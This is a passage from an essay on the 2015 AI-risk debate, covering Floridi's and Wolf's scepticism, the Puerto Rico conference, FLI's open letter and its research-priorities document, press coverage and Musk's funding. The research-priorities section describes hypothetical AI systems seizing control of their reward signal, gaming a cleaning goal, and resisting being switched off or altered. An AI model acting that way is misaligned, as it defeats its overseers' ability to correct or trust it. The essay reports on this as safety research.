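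Floridi's evidence about the state of AI has held up least well. Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. Floridi wrote that a machine passes if the judge can't tell the difference 70 per cent of the time, and that there had been "no progress" so far. Turing's own forecast was easier to meet. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, met both standards, with judges taking it for the person 73 per cent of the time.

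Floridi also cites a 2015 competition in which a judge said that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program that won the consolation prize replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily. Software agents, though not vacuum cleaners, can also book a holiday with their user's card, but they do so for the user.

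He concludes from these premises that existing "smart" technologies are no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. His choice of examples made this conclusion easier to support. He used Deep Blue, from 1997, and Watson, from 2011, but left out DeepMind's Atari program, which had learned its games by playing them. Like that program, the large language models that later made his Turing-test evidence out of date are trained neural networks, so at least some of the technology of 2016 did lead to more capable AI.

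His subtler argument, which is harder to settle, was that machines succeed because people rebuild the world to suit them, as car makers do when they design a factory around its robots. Language models don't need a specially built factory, but they depend on the huge quantity of text that people have put into digital form.

Floridi ends by saying that people are the problem, and that the priority should be avoiding damaging mistakes in the design and use of technology. Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since a badly specified goal is a mistake in design. The best reply to the rest is one Bostrom gave Thornhill six months later. Some critics had told him that the control problem was easy or would never arise, and others that it was impossible to solve. Both groups concluded that nobody needed to work on it now. Bostrom said that finding out just before human-level AI arrived that it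 was too late to keep control "seems like a stupid place to be". He thought the problem might be hard but soluble if people started early and brought enough mathematical talent to it.

Doubters do not have to draw Floridi's conclusion. In early 2015 the University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence ran what it called an unscientific survey of its students, staff and associates. Only 11 current and former faculty members replied. Nine of them said AI would not threaten human existence, but seven thought research into its possible harms was worthwhile, so at least five held both views.

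### An economist reconsiders

Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, doubted instead that new technologies were likely to have more than a modest effect on productivity. In *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think*, a column of 29 January 2025, Wolf (2025) recalled writing a "generally sceptical" article on the subject in 2015. He does not name the article or say where it appeared, but it was probably "Same as It Ever Was", an essay he published that summer in the American journal Foreign Affairs, not in the FT.

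"The next few years might at last prove me wrong," Wolf now wrote. He had just heard Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis described AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. His rule of thumb was that working out one structure takes a doctoral student an entire PhD, and AlphaFold had predicted 200 million. Wolf thought problem-solving on this scale could speed up productivity growth, which had been modest for decades.

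He remained unconvinced. He cited a 2023 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger, which allowed for either a modest effect on productivity or a large and disruptive one. He also doubted that the machines were geniuses yet, and proposed testing this by giving an AI all the physics known up to 1906 and seeing whether it produced Einstein's general theory of relativity. Hassabis has since proposed his own "Einstein Test" for general AI, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

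Wolf's scepticism was always narrower than Floridi's. By his own account, he also wrote in the 2015 article that if AI was about to surpass all human intelligence, "everything must change". His modest forecast applied only if that did not happen, so a decade of weak productivity growth could support the forecast without showing whether Musk and Hawking were wrong.

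## The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and Musk's donation

Researchers, executives and philosophers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group founded in 2014 to reduce existential risks, hosted the meeting, and CSER and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped with money and organisation. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no media were present, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without the speaker's permission. FLI called this "Chatham House Rules", but the usual version lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't say who said it. FLI also kept the conference quiet until it was over, so newspapers could report only its outcomes.

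Most of the scientific organising committee worked on AI for a living. It included all three founders of DeepMind, the research directors of Google and Microsoft, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. FLI's caption to the group photograph names nearly 80 people, including Musk, Bostrom and Google's general counsel.

Bostrom and Musk spoke at one of the five main sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on the Sunday afternoon. Demis Hassabis had spoken that morning on how and when human-level AI might arrive. Other sessions covered jobs and the law.

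Many speakers later released their talks, and some were blunter than anything FLI published. The 2015 Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton saw "certainly a significant chance" of human-level AI within the lifetimes of everyone present, and said such machines "will not be under our control".

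### What the letter asked for

FLI published an open letter on Sunday 11 January, the date of its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). Musk told his 1.44 million Twitter followers about it the same day, according to Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015).

The letter is short and mild. In the text given in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories begin with recent successes such as speech recognition and driverless vehicles, and express hope of ending disease and poverty. They then recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mention "pitfalls" without naming any, and never use the words "danger", "risk" or "superintelligence". They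 don't ask anyone to stop or slow down.

The detail is in an attached document on research priorities. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is a later version of that document. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its short-term priorities with jobs. It calls for forecasts of which occupations machines will take over and in what order, and for studies of remedies such as retraining and a basic income. In law, it lists liability for driverless cars as a question. According to the paper, if the cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The paper also calls for research on whether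 autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them and enforce the ban.

The remaining short-term topics belong to computer science and come under four headings, which the authors use again for the long term.

| Heading | Short-term question | Added long-term difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | It may rewrite itself many times |
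| Validity | Are those requirements what people wanted? | Nobody can write down human preferences for every situation |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | People may need protection from the system itself |
| Control | Can people step in once it is running? | It may have a reason to resist being switched off or altered |

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof that a system is correct has this form:

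if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

A system can still do harm when the proof is sound, either because φ is false, as in the Flash Crash, or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its designers should have made a clean floor the goal. No proof would reveal the mistake, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

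A year later in the FT, Floridi used a vacuum cleaner as an example of how little machines can do. The vacuum cleaner described in the research priorities document is no more intelligent, but it still goes wrong.

### Long-term control

Verification becomes harder if a system can improve itself. One safeguard would be to let it change its own code only after proving that the new version is safe, but a program can't establish in any straightforward way that a successor with equally powerful reasoning will reason correctly. This follows from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Russell and colleagues don't know whether anyone can get round this problem.

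Like Bostrom, they doubt that programmers could list human values. Even a complete formal version of the law was far beyond the methods of the time, and it would work badly because lawmakers assume that sensible people will interpret what they write. Training by reward has a different weakness, since a sufficiently capable system might seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. Programmers would not have to list values, but they would need an accurate account of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes, which is difficult because people often act against their own interests.

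The section on control takes up Bostrom's point that a system with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off. The authors call a system without this tendency "corrigible" and think designing one is a tractable problem. They also suggest studying goals of limited scope and finding out when acquiring resources is a system's best strategy. The last suggestion is useful because it would test a step in Bostrom's argument that most of the other suggestions assume.

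They justify this work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down. But an insurer promises to pay after a fire, whereas nobody could promise that research in 2015 would make a machine decades later any safer. The case for spending therefore also depends on the research being useful, and their detailed list of problems is their best evidence that it might be.

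### "Scientists and investors warn on AI"

The FT covered the letter on 12 January in an article by Tim Bradshaw, one of its technology reporters, headlined *Scientists and investors warn on AI*. The letter contains a recommendation but no warning. Bradshaw described it more accurately than the headline did, writing that it was "careful to highlight both the positive and negative effects" of AI, "rather than fear-mongering".

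Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, which may explain the mismatch. The word "warn" had some basis, since Musk and Hawking had both given warnings in the previous few months and the attached document discusses losing control of AI. But the headline attributes their alarm to everyone who signed. "Investors" is also an odd choice, although it suits the FT's readers. The prominent signatories included Tallinn and two people from the venture capital firm Founders Fund, but most of the others were academics or company researchers.

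Other outlets went further. Live Science's headline, *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*, also uses "warn" and adds a takeover. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) also got the content wrong, saying that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress in the field". The signatories recommended research but made no such pledge, and a company could sign without changing any of its plans.

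Phys.org's plainer headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), published the same day as Bradshaw's article, is close to the letter's message. The FT's headline falls somewhere between Phys.org's and CNET's. Readers who reached Bradshaw's sentence about fear-mongering would have been better informed than those who read only the headline.

### What the signatures showed

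The first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported that the total had passed 150 by Monday and that Musk and Hawking both sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The count has since reached 11,251. FLI (2016) confirmed signatures by email, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had a team member review them. These checks make fake names less likely, but the signatories are not necessarily a representative sample of AI researchers.

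The signatories included the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in the United States; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI; and an IBM vice-president responsible for work such as Watson. Oren Etzioni also signed, though he was sceptical about the danger. According to Bloomberg, Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name.

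Etzioni's signature suggests that signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with Musk. A researcher could have signed because of driverless cars or superintelligence, or to reassure the public that the field took safety seriously. An AI researcher who wrote about the letter in The Conversation thought that more imminent dangers needed attention, a view consistent with everything in the letter.

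Journalists nonetheless argued for months about whether AI researchers agreed with Musk. Bloomberg headlined its February article *Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So*. Popular Science claimed that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". Articles kept citing the same few people as evidence, among them Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun was also an early signatory of the open letter, as CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* noted. He could think the danger remote and still favour research on making AI reliable.

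Slate Star Codex answered with a list of prominent researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. The list included Russell, Sutton and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Legg had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, after which the risks would "start to become practically important". Hassabis told the FT that the danger was remote, so a journalist could have quoted a DeepMind founder in support of either side.

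The counter-list refutes the claim that no real expert was worried. It can't show how many experts were worried, because the blogger chose people for their strong views, much as the journalists had chosen Ng and LeCun. Some entries are more about when machines might surpass people than about whether they would be dangerous. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, expected robots to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

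Better evidence comes from an AAAI panel of 2008–09, which Russell and his co-authors quote in the research priorities document. The panel's subgroup on long-term concerns reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but also a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. Six years later, the press treated doubt about the scenario and support for research as the views of opposing camps. The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, later helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter.

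### Where the money went

Musk pledged $10m to FLI on 15 January, four days after the letter came out. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduced FLI's announcement, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. Citing the researchers was shrewd, since his critics usually complained that he knew less about AI than the people building it. But the letter was hardly what persuaded him, as he had called AI a probable existential threat three months earlier.

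According to CSER (2015), applicants from any country could compete for the money, most of which would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* gave a different impression. Better instructions for a vacuum cleaner would be useful even if there were no threat of an uprising.

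FLI opened applications on 22 January and announced awards to 37 projects on 1 July. Musk had pledged $10m, but the first round came to about $7m, of which Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000, or roughly a sixth. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* nevertheless describes the awards as the use of Musk's $10m.

The largest award was $1.5m for a planned joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts the award at £1m, about the same at the exchange rate of the time, and names the recipients as Bostrom's institute and CSER. A study of how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000.

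About a fifth of the first round went to two groups already at the centre of the discussion. CSER had helped to pay for or organise the conference, and Musk was one of CSER's advisers. Few other institutions worked on the subject in 2015, so some overlap was hard to avoid, but a financial newspaper could reasonably have pointed it out.

It is unclear whether the FT reported the pledge. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) lists eight outlets that covered it, not including the FT. FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) mentions FT coverage of the letter but not of the donation. However, both lists are selective, and FLI's announcement of the letter also left the FT out of its list of coverage, even though Bradshaw had written about the letter.

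### From research to prohibition

On 22 October 2025 FLI released a very different statement, whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 700 people signed at first, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), including Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2015 letter. Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed too. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported that polling for FLI found that the public generally agreed. FLI now counts about 134,000 signatures, some twelve times as many as for the 2015 letter.

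In 2015 even people worried about superintelligence dismissed a ban. The Slate Star Codex post says that anyone who demands bans on AI research is "an idiot", and that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed. The 2025 statement is narrower than such a ban because it would leave most AI research legal, but unlike the 2015 letter, it asks companies to give something up. Its signatories want evidence of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence, whereas the 2015 signatories wanted safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable AI.

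A ban on developing superintelligence would also have to define it, which the 2015 letter did not need to do. Russell and his co-authors had asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban would be enforceable. Both questions are harder for superintelligence. Inspectors can examine a weapon that exists, but a ban on developing superintelligence would have to stop a project before its system greatly exceeded human performance, when the project might look much like legal ones.
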